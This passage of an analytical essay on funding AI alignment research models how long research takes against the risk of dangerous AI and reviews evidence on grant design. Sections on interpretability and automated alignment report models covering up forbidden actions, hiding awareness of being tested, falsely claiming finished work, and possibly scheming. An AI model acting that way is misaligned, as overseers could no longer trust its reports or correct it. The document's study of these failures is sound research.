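Slowing development lowers *h*, and more funding lowers *t*. Because the formula multiplies the two, cutting *h* by some percentage does as much good as cutting *t* by the same percentage. With ten teams already at work, unlimited money would cut *t* by only 13%, so any slowdown that lowers *h* by more than 13% does more good than any amount of extra funding. But when only one team is at work, adding a second cuts *t* by 30%, and a donor can pay for a second team much more easily than governments can slow the whole industry by 30%.

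If every developer paused for a year while the research continued, the chance of the research finishing first would rise from 40% to 44% at *h* = 0.1, and from 6% to about 9% at *h* = 0.3. Such a pause would help slightly more than doubling the number of teams from ten to twenty.

Anthropic recently postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The delay is long for a company whose lead may be only a few months, but it gives researchers very little extra time. Even if every developer waited six weeks, the chance of the research finishing first at *h* = 0.3 would rise from 6.3% to 6.6%.

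Treating *h* as constant is a simplification. If *h* is low now and rises as models improve, short projects do better than the formula suggests and long ones do worse.

### How far expectations differ

People disagree enormously about *h*, partly because they are forecasting different things.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much to run as the human labour. Panel members forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it does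 happen by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

In surveys it ran in August 2026 and published in October, Anthropic asked whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery by 2030, a much narrower milestone. Of the 1,334 employees who answered, 91% thought it would, compared with 39% of 10,980 American adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. By September the public figure was 44%.

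The two groups agreed much more about the present. About a quarter of each thought an existing system could already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. The median employee expects AI to be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. This is probably the most relevant answer for research programmes.

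These forecasts, 2030 for one milestone and 2050 for the other, could both be right. A system could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be a worse lawyer than good human lawyers, or be too expensive. Neither date is for dangerous AI, which might come before the institute's AGI or well after it. Anthropic's employees often use models that the public hasn't seen, but they work for a company whose value depends on high expectations.

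Geoffrey Irving's forecast is more directly about the danger. Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and now has the same job at Resolution, expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, although he says it could take 10 to 20 (interview summarised in Reed, 2026).

We can turn these into rough values of *h*. If the experts' AGI forecast also applies to dangerous AI, there is about a 40% chance of dangerous AI by 2050, so *h* is about 0.02 and the 9.2-year programme has an 83% chance of finishing first. If dangerous AI has a 50% chance of arriving within two and a half years, the middle of Irving's shorter range, *h* is about 0.28 and the programme's chance is 8%.

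There is some evidence that the expert panel's forecasts of AI progress are too slow. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, in November 2026.

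The panel's forecasts for programming also look too low. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of the year. An Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. So *h* = 0.02 is probably too low. But a computer can check a proof or run a program, and most professional work is harder to score.

### Interpretability teams shorten their horizons

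Interpretability, which aimed to explain fully how a neural network works, was the best-known long bet in safety research. In 2023 researchers found that particular combinations of neurons seemed to stand for particular concepts, and the field attracted a lot of money. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that methods that had worked on toy networks then failed on real language models. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and a combination that supposedly meant "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. The piece also reports that attempts to use the maps for practical jobs such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods.

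The large corporate teams have since changed their priorities. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems it could solve directly, using experiments to measure its progress. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has similarly moved over the past year from seeking a full account of how models work towards research likely to help safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also exploring new ways to describe what happens in a model at different levels of detail.

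Lindsey's reasons are based more on present problems than on forecasts. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what the models write may miss misbehaviour. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. Research on these problems would be needed even if superintelligence were 30 years away.

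Research with a short horizon can still go fairly deep. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to translate another's internal activity into ordinary text, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the text alone. If the reconstruction is good, the text has kept much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped reveal cases where the model believed it was taking a test and didn't say so.

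But the teams may have given up on the long-term work too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In an image model where almost no last-layer neurons had made sense, ordinary design improvements made 99–100% of them easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and other researchers would need to confirm it. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and that demanding a payoff within ten years steers people away from such work.

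Companies with models to release will tend to favour research that could produce results sooner, whatever they think of longer-term work. This is a decent reason for somebody outside those companies to keep funding work towards a full explanation, at least until Cammarata's claim has been properly tested.

### Using AI to do the research

The main reply to the problem of serial work is that AI can do much of it. Anthropic already uses Claude this way for capability research. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were doing research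 and engineering at Anthropic.

Setting *n* to 30,000 agents in Amdahl's formula still leaves the 8 serial years. To do better, AI has to shorten the serial steps. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the best evidence that it can. They include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If a theorist can now find out in a week, rather than two years, whether a conjecture is true, a chain of ten conjectures would take ten weeks instead of twenty years.

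Irving thinks alignment theory may be unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs. Resolution is betting on this, though its founders aren't confident that it will work in time. They point out that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that current models are worse at this than the best people.

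Automation also speeds up capability research. If it makes dangerous AI arrive *a* times as fast and safety research go *b* times as fast, the chance that safety research finishes first becomes exp(−*ht* × *a*/*b*), so only the ratio of the two speedups matters. The 40% chance at *h* = 0.1 stays the same if automation doubles both speeds. It falls to 25% if capability research goes three times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, and rises to 54% if those two figures are swapped.

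Capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research. Its researchers can train a model, score it on a test, adjust and repeat, and they notice when an experiment produces a weak model. Some alignment tasks also work this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), automated researchers reduced ten known alignment failures. The comparison group was 28 people with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the failure in question. But all ten problems came with public tests or automated checks. The paper doesn't test whether the repairs last through extensive further training, and it warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research.

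### Why errors would be hard to catch

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines the open-ended part. It considers a scenario in which each generation of AI agents helps people decide whether the next is safe. Each time, someone has to estimate the probability that the new agent isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. The paper sets aside the risk that scheming agents could sabotage the research, and argues that honest agents could also produce an estimate that is convincing but badly wrong.

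Research tasks can be crisp or fuzzy. Proving a theorem is crisp because the criteria are clear and experts agree on the answer. Deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one is fuzzy, and people often make systematic errors in such judgements. Alignment researchers can't avoid these judgements because they can't put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. They rely instead on substitutes such as honesty tests.

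People make these mistakes too, but an AI's could be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some errors would be unlike any that a person makes. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, where the model under test could read it. Reviewers would also have far more papers to read, and might not be able to follow some of the arguments. Models already misreport their work. GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples.

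Correct papers can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies test a new model for scheming, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if all ten depend on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and the studies are worthless, the chance of missing the scheming is about 10%. Agents with the same weights and training data probably share many such assumptions, some of which nobody has noticed.

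One proposed remedy is to have two AIs debate a claim in front of a human judge, so that each exposes the other's mistakes. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Irving describes experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems this way. One winning strategy was to give an argument so complicated that neither debater could find its flaw. The honest debater could say that something was wrong but not where, which didn't persuade the judge. Irving says there is still no good solution.

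Other sciences correct mistaken theories through further research. An experiment in 1887 gave evidence against the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light waves, but physicists gave up the idea only after Einstein published his theory of special relativity in 1905. Alignment researchers may not have 18 years to correct a mistaken theory, and its first real test could be the release of a dangerous system.

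Human checking could therefore become the new serial work. Suppose AI cuts the programme from 9.2 years to 3, with people spending nearly all of those 3 years checking results, but also doubles *h* from 0.3 to 0.6. The chance of finishing first then rises from 6% to 17%, so the research would probably still come too late.

### Dividing money between short and long bets

A funder has to choose without knowing *h*. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work on the problem.

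Uncertainty about *h* makes long research more likely to finish in time than the average value of *h* suggests. Suppose a funder thinks *h* is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.3. The 9.2-year programme has an 83% chance of finishing first at the lower rate and a 6% chance at the higher one. The funder should average these chances, which gives about 45%. Averaging the rates instead gives an *h* of 0.16 and a chance of only 23%. Because long research is so likely to finish first if the danger is distant, it is worth a lot even to someone who thinks this is only half likely.

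A funder can use a simple model to split a budget between long and short research based on that chance. Let *q* be the chance that long research finishes in time, and assume that short research always does. Suppose long research is worth three times as much if it succeeds, because its methods would still work on superintelligence, and that doubling what either kind achieves takes four times the money. The best split is then (3*q*)² dollars on long research for every dollar on short research.

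| What the funder believes | Chance that long research finishes first | Share of money for long bets |
|---|---|---|
| *h* = 0.3 | 6% | 3% |
| *h* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.02 | 45% | 64% |
| *h* = 0.02 | 83% | 86% |

The factor of three is a guess, and the answer is sensitive to it. If long research were worth no more than short research, the funder in the middle row should give it only 17% of the budget. So two people who agree about timelines can still disagree about the budget if one of them thinks today's quick fixes will keep working on much stronger models.

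The timing of funding also matters. A short project delayed by a year can start with better tools, but a long one will finish about a year late, and a bigger budget later can't recover much of that time once the parallel work has enough people. It therefore makes sense to start the serial parts of several long programmes now, with small teams, and to add people when there is work to divide. Most of the remaining money can go to short projects, including ones that make the long programmes faster. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a cheap project of this kind, in which one team uses an AI to hide errors in a set of research papers and a second team sees how many it can find with an AI's help.

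## How long to fund researchers, and when to stop

A funder that starts several long programmes with small teams has to decide how many years to promise each team and what would make it stop paying. If it judges results after a year or two, researchers will pick work that is sure to look good by then. If it never judges them, it may pay for the wrong approach for a decade.

### Why early failure has to be safe

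*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) uses economic theory to show that the best incentive scheme for getting people to try new things tolerates, or even rewards, early failure and rewards later success.

Suppose a scientist has a familiar method that gives a good result in any year with 50% probability. A new method has a 40% chance of being excellent, meaning it works 90% of the time, and a 60% chance of being nearly useless, meaning it works 10% of the time. In the first year, the new method's chance of success is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%, which is lower than the familiar method's. But trying it gives the scientist evidence about how good it is. If they keep the new method when it works and go back to the old one when it doesn't, their chance of a good result in the second year is 62%.

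A funder that renews grants on the first year's result therefore gives the scientist a reason to play safe, since the chance of a good result that year is 50% for playing safe and 42% for exploring. If the funder ignores the first year and judges the second, exploring is the better choice. The gain from exploring also grows with time. Over two years, a scientist who explores averages 1.04 good results, compared with 1 for a scientist who doesn't. Over ten years, the averages are 6 and 5.

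A scientist who gets paid whatever happens may not try very hard, so Manso's scheme rewards late success. It also needs job security, a long-term commitment that the funder can't go back on, and quick feedback on how the work is going.

*Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2011) tested the theory in a laboratory, where people ran a simulated lemonade stand. Those who were not penalised for early failure and were paid for later success explored more than people on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay, and were more likely to find a new strategy. The threat of dismissal discouraged exploration, but a payment on dismissal offset some of the harm. The task was much shorter and simpler than running a research group, so the results may not carry over.

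### The Howard Hughes study

The best-known evidence about real scientists comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American biomedical charity. In the 1990s it appointed investigators for five years at a time, let them change direction freely, and usually renewed them. It gave those it dropped two more years of support. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, pays for a project with specific aims and stops at once if the NIH doesn't renew it.

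*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists under the two systems. It followed the work of 73 investigators, whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995, through 2006. The comparison groups were 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes and 92 holders of the NIH's MERIT award, which goes to highly promising projects and can extend a grant to about ten years.

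The groups were not equally good to begin with, so the economists made two adjustments. They gave more weight to comparison scientists who resembled HHMI's choices in traits such as publications, funding and career age. They also compared changes in output instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. If HHMI investigators' output rises by 50% after appointment while that of similar scientists rises by 10% over the same years, the economists attribute only the extra rise to HHMI.

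The research blog Nintil goes through the resulting estimates in detail. Compared with the early prize winners, an HHMI appointment had these effects:

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | 96% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's worst earlier work | 35% more |

A scientist who writes 39% more papers can be expected to have about 35% more failures, so the extra failures are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they seem. Azoulay and colleagues stress them because a charity that merely picked the best scientists would not be expected to produce more failures.

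The evidence on whether HHMI investigators took up new topics is mixed. After appointment, their keywords overlapped with their earlier ones about 18% less than the prize winners' did, which suggests they moved further from their old subjects. Their keywords were also newer, but only by about ten days (0.027 years), and the difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero in the more cautious estimate.

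HHMI investigators had a smaller advantage over the MERIT holders than over the prize winners. MIT News compared the groups' raw output in its report on a 2009 draft of the paper. HHMI investigators wrote twice as many papers in the top 5% as the prize winners and three times as many in the top 1%. They wrote about as many top-5% papers as the MERIT holders, and 50% more in the top 1%. Since MERIT holders also have unusually long grants, the smaller gap is consistent with grant length mattering, but also with the NIH having picked better scientists for MERIT than the prize committees had.

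### How much of the effect is real

A 96% increase is very large for a change in how a charity hands out money, but it comes from the method that Azoulay and colleagues admit is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointment. As Nintil points out, their other method gives 43%, which would still be a large increase for most funders.

The harder problem is that HHMI chose from an elite. Before appointment, its investigators had 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the prize winners. Weighting can correct for this only if the economists have the information HHMI used. Their statistical model explains just 16% of the variation in who got an appointment, and HHMI's judges had also read the candidates' work and interviewed them. Nintil compares this with picking investment managers by past returns. Some of the comparison scientists may have looked as good as the HHMI investigators because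 of a lucky streak, in which case their output would have fallen back whoever funded them.

HHMI gave its investigators money and prestige as well as time. It spent roughly $1 million a year on each, and a famous award attracts good students. Each HHMI investigator trained 1.13 future prize winners on average, compared with 0.24 for each early prize winner in the comparison group. But HHMI's money partly replaced NIH funding. Its investigators had 1.35 times as much NIH funding as the comparison group before appointment and 0.82 times as much by the end of their careers.

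HHMI's terms were also not much longer than the NIH's. Azoulay and colleagues describe the typical NIH grant as lasting three years, but Nintil finds that fewer than 10% of these grants are that short, and that five years is now normal. The big difference is in renewal. HHMI renews more than 80% of its investigators, while the chance of renewing a standard NIH grant starts at about 30%. A scientist who wanted 20 years of support in five-year terms would need three renewals. If those rates held every time, the chance of getting all three would be 51% (0.8³) at HHMI and 3% (0.3³) at the NIH. So a funder can give researchers a long horizon without a long contract, if the researchers have good reason to expect renewal.

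Azoulay told MIT News that the study did not mean the NIH should turn itself into HHMI, and called the study "the first word on the topic, not the last." He said that science also needs people to refine discoveries, and that nobody knows the right mix of exploration and refinement. He has also said that it isn't clear how well HHMI's model would work on a much larger scale.

The NIH has its own version, the Pioneer Award, which gives selected scientists about $700,000 a year for five years to follow a broad research plan. In an evaluation of the first 35 winners, 94 experts rated 1,923 papers by Pioneers and several comparison groups. They rated the Pioneers' work well above that of similar NIH-funded scientists and only slightly below that of HHMI investigators. HHMI investigators get a median of 16 years of support, so perhaps most of the benefit comes from the first five years of freedom.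 The Pioneers also cost more, and for the same money a random selection of standard grants would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more citations in total. Long, free funding seems better suited to producing a few outstanding results than many decent ones. That probably makes it right for an unsolved problem like alignment, where one method that works could be worth more than a hundred small improvements.

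### Does a longer grant change what researchers do?

Myers and Tham (2023) used a survey experiment in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* to separate the effect of a grant's length from the effects of money and talent. They asked professors at the 150 best-funded American research universities how an imaginary grant would change their research. They randomly chose the size and length of each professor's grant, up to $2 million and ten years.

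Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Those without tenure may have felt that a failure could still end their careers when the grant ran out. Even for tenured professors, changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. If the effect grew in proportion, which nobody has tested, lengthening a grant from three years to seven would change that chance by about nine points.

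Professors with longer or larger grants said they would put less emphasis on speed, whether or not they had tenure. Myers and Tham infer from this that much of the racing in science is for the next grant. Secure funding might keep safety researchers from rushing out weak results to impress a funder, though it would not stop companies from racing each other.

The professors also cared much more about a grant's size than its length. On average, they would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it last another year, and they valued a 1% increase in size nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in length. But the grant was hypothetical, and they probably expected to find other funding later. A researcher who didn't expect other funding might value the extra year more.

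Another way to give researchers security is block funding, which doesn't make them compete for each project. Japan is a good place to study it because professors there have had both block and competitive funding. Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, surveyed the scientists behind 1,399 papers from 2001 to 2006 about who had funded the work. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that are rarely cited together.

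Wang and colleagues found that competitively funded papers were more novel on average, the opposite of what they had expected. But among assistant professors and women, block-funded papers were relatively more novel. The result for women is less certain because women led only 5% of the papers and the result loses statistical significance under other definitions of competitive funding. Wang and colleagues also found signs that reviewers were less open to junior scientists' novel ideas, and that these scientists became more conventional after winning a grant, perhaps because they felt bound to deliver what they had promised.

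Japanese block funding was also very different from an HHMI appointment. It gave a professor's whole group about $25,000 a year, and nobody had selected the recipients for their ideas. So the study is evidence against funding researchers without selection, but it has little bearing on choosing people carefully and then leaving them alone.

The findings seem to disagree about who benefits from security. In Myers and Tham's survey, people with tenure benefit. But *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports a study by Veugelers and colleagues in which winning a European Research Council grant made early-career scientists more likely to do risky research but had no such effect on advanced ones. These grants typically last five years, and one can substitute for tenure for a young scientist in a way that an extra year on an ordinary grant can't. The evidence is thin, but both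 results are consistent with the idea that extra time helps when it removes a real threat to someone's career.

### Two programmes that kept the wrong plan

Long-term funding can also go wrong, and Japan's Fifth Generation project is a famous example in AI. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry started it in 1982 as a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages. The ministry set up a new institute in Tokyo, borrowed young researchers from the big electronics companies, and spent more than ¥50 billion, then roughly $400 million, over about eleven years.

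The project had the steady money and stable mission that supporters of long-term research ask for, but its plan also committed it to one method. The institute's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, had chosen logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. If the programmer writes that Aiko is Ken's parent, Ken is Yui's parent, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can infer that Aiko is Yui's grandparent. Fuchi's team wanted to build everything on this idea, from the reasoning software to special machines with hundreds of processors working at once.

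The engineers did much of what they had promised. The plan called for 100 million to 1 billion logical steps per second, and the last prototypes exceeded the lower figure. But hardly anyone wanted the machines, because ordinary computers had improved so fast that special hardware offered too little advantage. Hand-written rules were also poorly suited to the ambiguity of language and images. In 1986, four years into the project, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed in an influential paper how to train neural networks with several layers, the approach behind today's AI. The project continued to use logic until the end. The ministry then gave the software away, and the project's main benefit was probably a generation of Japanese researchers with experience of parallel computing.

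Logic programming was a reasonable choice for Japan's Fifth Generation project in 1982, when many experts expected rule-based systems to transform business. The plan divided the work into three stages, which gave the researchers natural points to reconsider. They used these to switch to a programming language better suited to parallel machines, but they didn't reconsider logic programming itself. The project also helped to start a race. The United States and Britain responded with large computing programmes of their own, partly because Japan had presented the project as a bid for technological leadership.

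The European Union's Human Brain Project made a similar mistake but corrected more of it. It began in October 2013 with a planned budget of about €1.2 billion over ten years. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate the whole human brain on a computer. Many neuroscientists thought this was premature, because nobody knew which details of the brain's cells and connections a simulation would need.

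In 2014 the project's leaders cut research on cognition (how people perceive, remember and decide) from the core plan. That July, more than 150 scientists criticised the project's narrowness and management in an open letter to the European Commission. They asked for an independent review and threatened a boycott. The letter had over 750 signatures within two months. A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in March 2015. The project replaced its three-man executive, which included Markram, with a larger board and brought cognition back.

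The project ended in 2023, after spending about €600 million and involving some 500 scientists. It had produced detailed brain atlases and a shared computing platform for neuroscience, but no simulation of a whole human brain. The project could change course partly because the Commission had committed only €54 million to the first 30 months, so most of the money was still to come when the protest began. Even so, it got a proper review only after a public revolt.

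HHMI committed its money to researchers, who could drop an idea when it stopped working. The Fifth Generation and Human Brain projects each committed money to a plan run by its designers. This suggests that a funder should make long commitments to researchers and much shorter ones to any particular method.

### How long the first term should be

A line of research that will eventually work may produce no convincing results for years. Suppose a funder supports 30 groups at $1 million a year each, and ten of them have a sound approach. A sound approach takes an average of 2.5 years to produce its first convincing result, and its chance of doing so stays constant until it does. An unsound approach never produces one. At the first review, the funder closes every group that has no convincing result.

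| First review | Sound groups closed by mistake | Money spent on unsound groups for each extra sound group saved |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 30% | – |
| After 5 years | 14% | $24 million |
| After 7 years | 6% | $54 million |

Moving the review from three years to five spends another $40 million on the 20 unsound groups and saves 1.7 sound ones on average. Moving it from five to seven spends another $40 million and saves only 0.7 more. These numbers are guesses, but in general each extra year saves fewer sound groups than the last.

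A funder could save a lot of money by reviewing projects earlier. Nintil discusses a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and quickly ending those that show no promise. Nintil objects that the model treats the supply of projects as fixed. Scientists who expect a review after one year will not propose projects that need four years, so the funder will never see the ideas it hoped to select.

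Funders can support researchers for years and still stop failing projects early, as long as closing a project doesn't end the researcher's funding. A group with five secure years can try an idea, abandon it after ten months and start another, and its members have little reason to defend a failing method to save their jobs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team showed that this is possible when it gave up trying to explain networks fully but kept working on safety. A sensible default is to fund people for five years and review their methods much more often.

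### What to judge at renewal

When a project fails, a funder often can't tell whether the scientist took a worthwhile risk or did very little work. Gross and Bergstrom (*Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, 2024) argue that rewards for hard work therefore conflict with rewards for taking risks. Scientists play safe if the funder punishes failure, but some will stop trying if it forgives every failure.

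Reviewers need other evidence of effort, which is easier to find in AI research because experiments leave code, logs and records of computer use. They can check what a group ran, whether the tests could have shown that its idea was wrong, and how soon it acted on bad results. Reviewers should also expect some failures. Six of 21 Pioneers in an early evaluation thought their project had failed, and seven had changed direction. If every group in a portfolio reports success, the projects are probably too cautious or the groups are overstating their results.

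HHMI's two reviews offer a good model. Its investigators thought the first was fairly lax, with reviewers more interested in whether they had started new and uncertain projects than in their achievements. Azoulay and colleagues found that the second depended much more on performance. This is close to Manso's scheme, in which early failure is safe and late success pays. A safety programme could do the same:

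| When | What reviewers judge | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Whether a line of work has met a stopping condition | The group shrinks or closes that line and starts another |
| Year 4 | Effort, ambition and honesty about failures | Five more years, or an exit grant |
| Year 9 | What the group has found, and whether others use it | Five more years, or an exit grant |

Reviews in years 4 and 9 give people a year's notice. The exit grant could then pay two-thirds of the old budget for one year and one-third for the next, so that students can finish and staff can find other jobs. Each grant adds up to one year's budget. If the funder renews 80% of groups, one in five receives the grant, so the average cost is a fifth of a year's budget per five-year term, or only 4% of the term's funding. Every group can then take risks knowing that it won't have to close immediately after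 a bad review.

### Deciding in advance when to stop a line of work

People rarely agree that their own approach has failed, so before the work starts, the research group and the funder should write down what would count as failure. A useful condition has a date and a test that an outsider can run. For example, an interpretability method might count as having failed if, after 18 months, it can't find hidden goals that a separate team has planted in a model more often than a simple baseline does. Researchers lost confidence in earlier interpretability work partly because it failed to beat simpler methods.

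Some conditions should cover changes outside the programme. The Fifth Generation project could have agreed to stop building specialised computers once ordinary ones ran the same programs about as fast for the same money. An alignment group that studies what models write while they reason could agree to reconsider its research if leading models stop reasoning in readable text.

Someone other than the research line's leader should decide whether a condition has been met. The American research agency ARPA gets some of this benefit by employing its programme managers for fixed terms, so each programme is eventually judged by someone who didn't choose it.

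Strict conditions would have ended work on some excellent ideas. Neural networks disappointed people for decades, and a funder with an 18-month test in the 1990s might well have abandoned them. In 2004, when most of the field had lost interest in them, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began supporting a small network of researchers under Geoffrey Hinton, with sums that were tiny by today's standards. So it often makes sense to cut a failed line of research to one or two people who still believe in it, and to restore the money if the evidence changes.

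Wrongly closing a programme may also do less harm than funders fear. Of the applicants who failed to win a Pioneer Award, 80% still pursued their idea at least partly, with other grants or without funding. Researchers are less likely to manage this if their work needs a lot of computing power.

### What changes in a fast-moving field

Manso's argument applies outside biology, but the right review interval depends on the field. If sound approaches in AI show their first convincing results in 15 months on average instead of 30, a review after two and a half years leads to no more mistakes than one after five years in the example above. A 15-month average is plausible for experimental work on existing models, but less so for alignment theory, where someone may need years to find the right definitions. A programme that does both should therefore review them at different intervals.

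Five-year terms are harder to justify if the funder expects dangerous AI soon. At the higher of the two rates used earlier, *h* = 0.3, there is a 78% chance that it arrives before the first term ends, against 10% at *h* = 0.02. A group with five years of secure funding can still publish something useful in its first month, but the funder has to reserve money for years four and five that it could spend on hiring more people now. A funder with short timelines might reasonably promise three years and a generous exit grant.

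AI safety funders also need different measures of success, because they can't wait more than a decade to count citations, as Azoulay and colleagues could in biology. Citations would be a poor guide anyway, since a method can be popular without making any system safer. Expert ratings like those in the Pioneer evaluation are faster, and so are tests by outside teams on models the group has never seen.

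Security may also be worth less to AI researchers than to biologists, because many AI researchers could earn far more at a company. If they prefer money to a longer term as strongly as Myers and Tham's professors did, a long contract won't make up for a low salary. It may still attract people who want to work on questions no company would pay for, and choosing such people could matter more than changing anyone's behaviour. Myers and Tham think grant design has most of its influence this way.

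Letting researchers change subject carries a risk in AI that is mostly absent in biology. An HHMI investigator who moved from one protein to another harmed nobody, but an alignment group that follows its most exciting result may end up making models more capable. A safety funder should let groups choose their methods but limit the purpose of the research, and agree with them on what they will do if a discovery turns out to be more useful for capability than for safety.

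Most current grants are shorter than any of this would suggest. Redwood Research's grant lasts two years and Epoch AI's lasts three. Coefficient Giving could give both organisations much of the security of a longer grant, at no immediate cost, by telling them now what would lead it to renew and how much notice they would get if it didn't.

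## Who pays, and how a programme stays independent

A promise to renew a grant is worth little if the funder goes bankrupt, or if a new minister takes over the budget and wants something else. Researchers who plan to work for ten years need to know who could stop their money, how quickly, and what that person may ask of them in the meantime. The usual terms differ a lot between the four main sources:

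| Source | Who can cut the money | How fast | What the funder may ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public budget | Ministers and legislators | At the next budget, though a new mission can come sooner | Work that serves national priorities |
| Philanthropy | One donor or a few staff | At renewal, or overnight if the donor fails | Research that fits the donor's view of what matters |
| Company | Executives | Within weeks, unless a contract prevents it | Useful results and good publicity |
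| Endowment | Nobody, if the gift is irrevocable, but bad markets shrink it | Over years | Only what the founding documents lay down |

### Governments can change the mission

In October 2026, a few days before its annual budget, the British government promised its AI Security Institute another £120 million for research, tests of new AI systems and technical standards. That is more than four times the £27 million in the institute's alignment fund. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for the money, though it does for some smaller items, such as £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's economic effects. Spread over four years, the £120 million would add £30 million a year.

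The funding was announced after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, and two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Governments can provide money quickly after a scare, then move it elsewhere once voters worry about something new. The British government also presented the wider package as a way to rely less on foreign technology, so safety is not its only aim for AI spending.

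The American government changed its priorities much faster. In late 2023 it set up an AI Safety Institute inside its standards agency, NIST, with a budget of about $10 million. In June 2025, five months into President Trump's second term, the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Secretary dismissed its earlier mission as "censorship". Wallsten interprets this as dismantling the institute and switching from safety to deregulation, which probably overstates the change. His inventory of AI institutions lists the centre's current work as setting standards and identifying risks, and in September 2025 the centre published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Still, the government was able to change the institute's purpose without abolishing it.

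Wallsten thinks something similar happened to the British institute in February 2025, when the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. But the institute has since opened its alignment fund and won the extra £120 million, so the new name may have narrowed its official scope but did not end its alignment work.

### Donors can disappear

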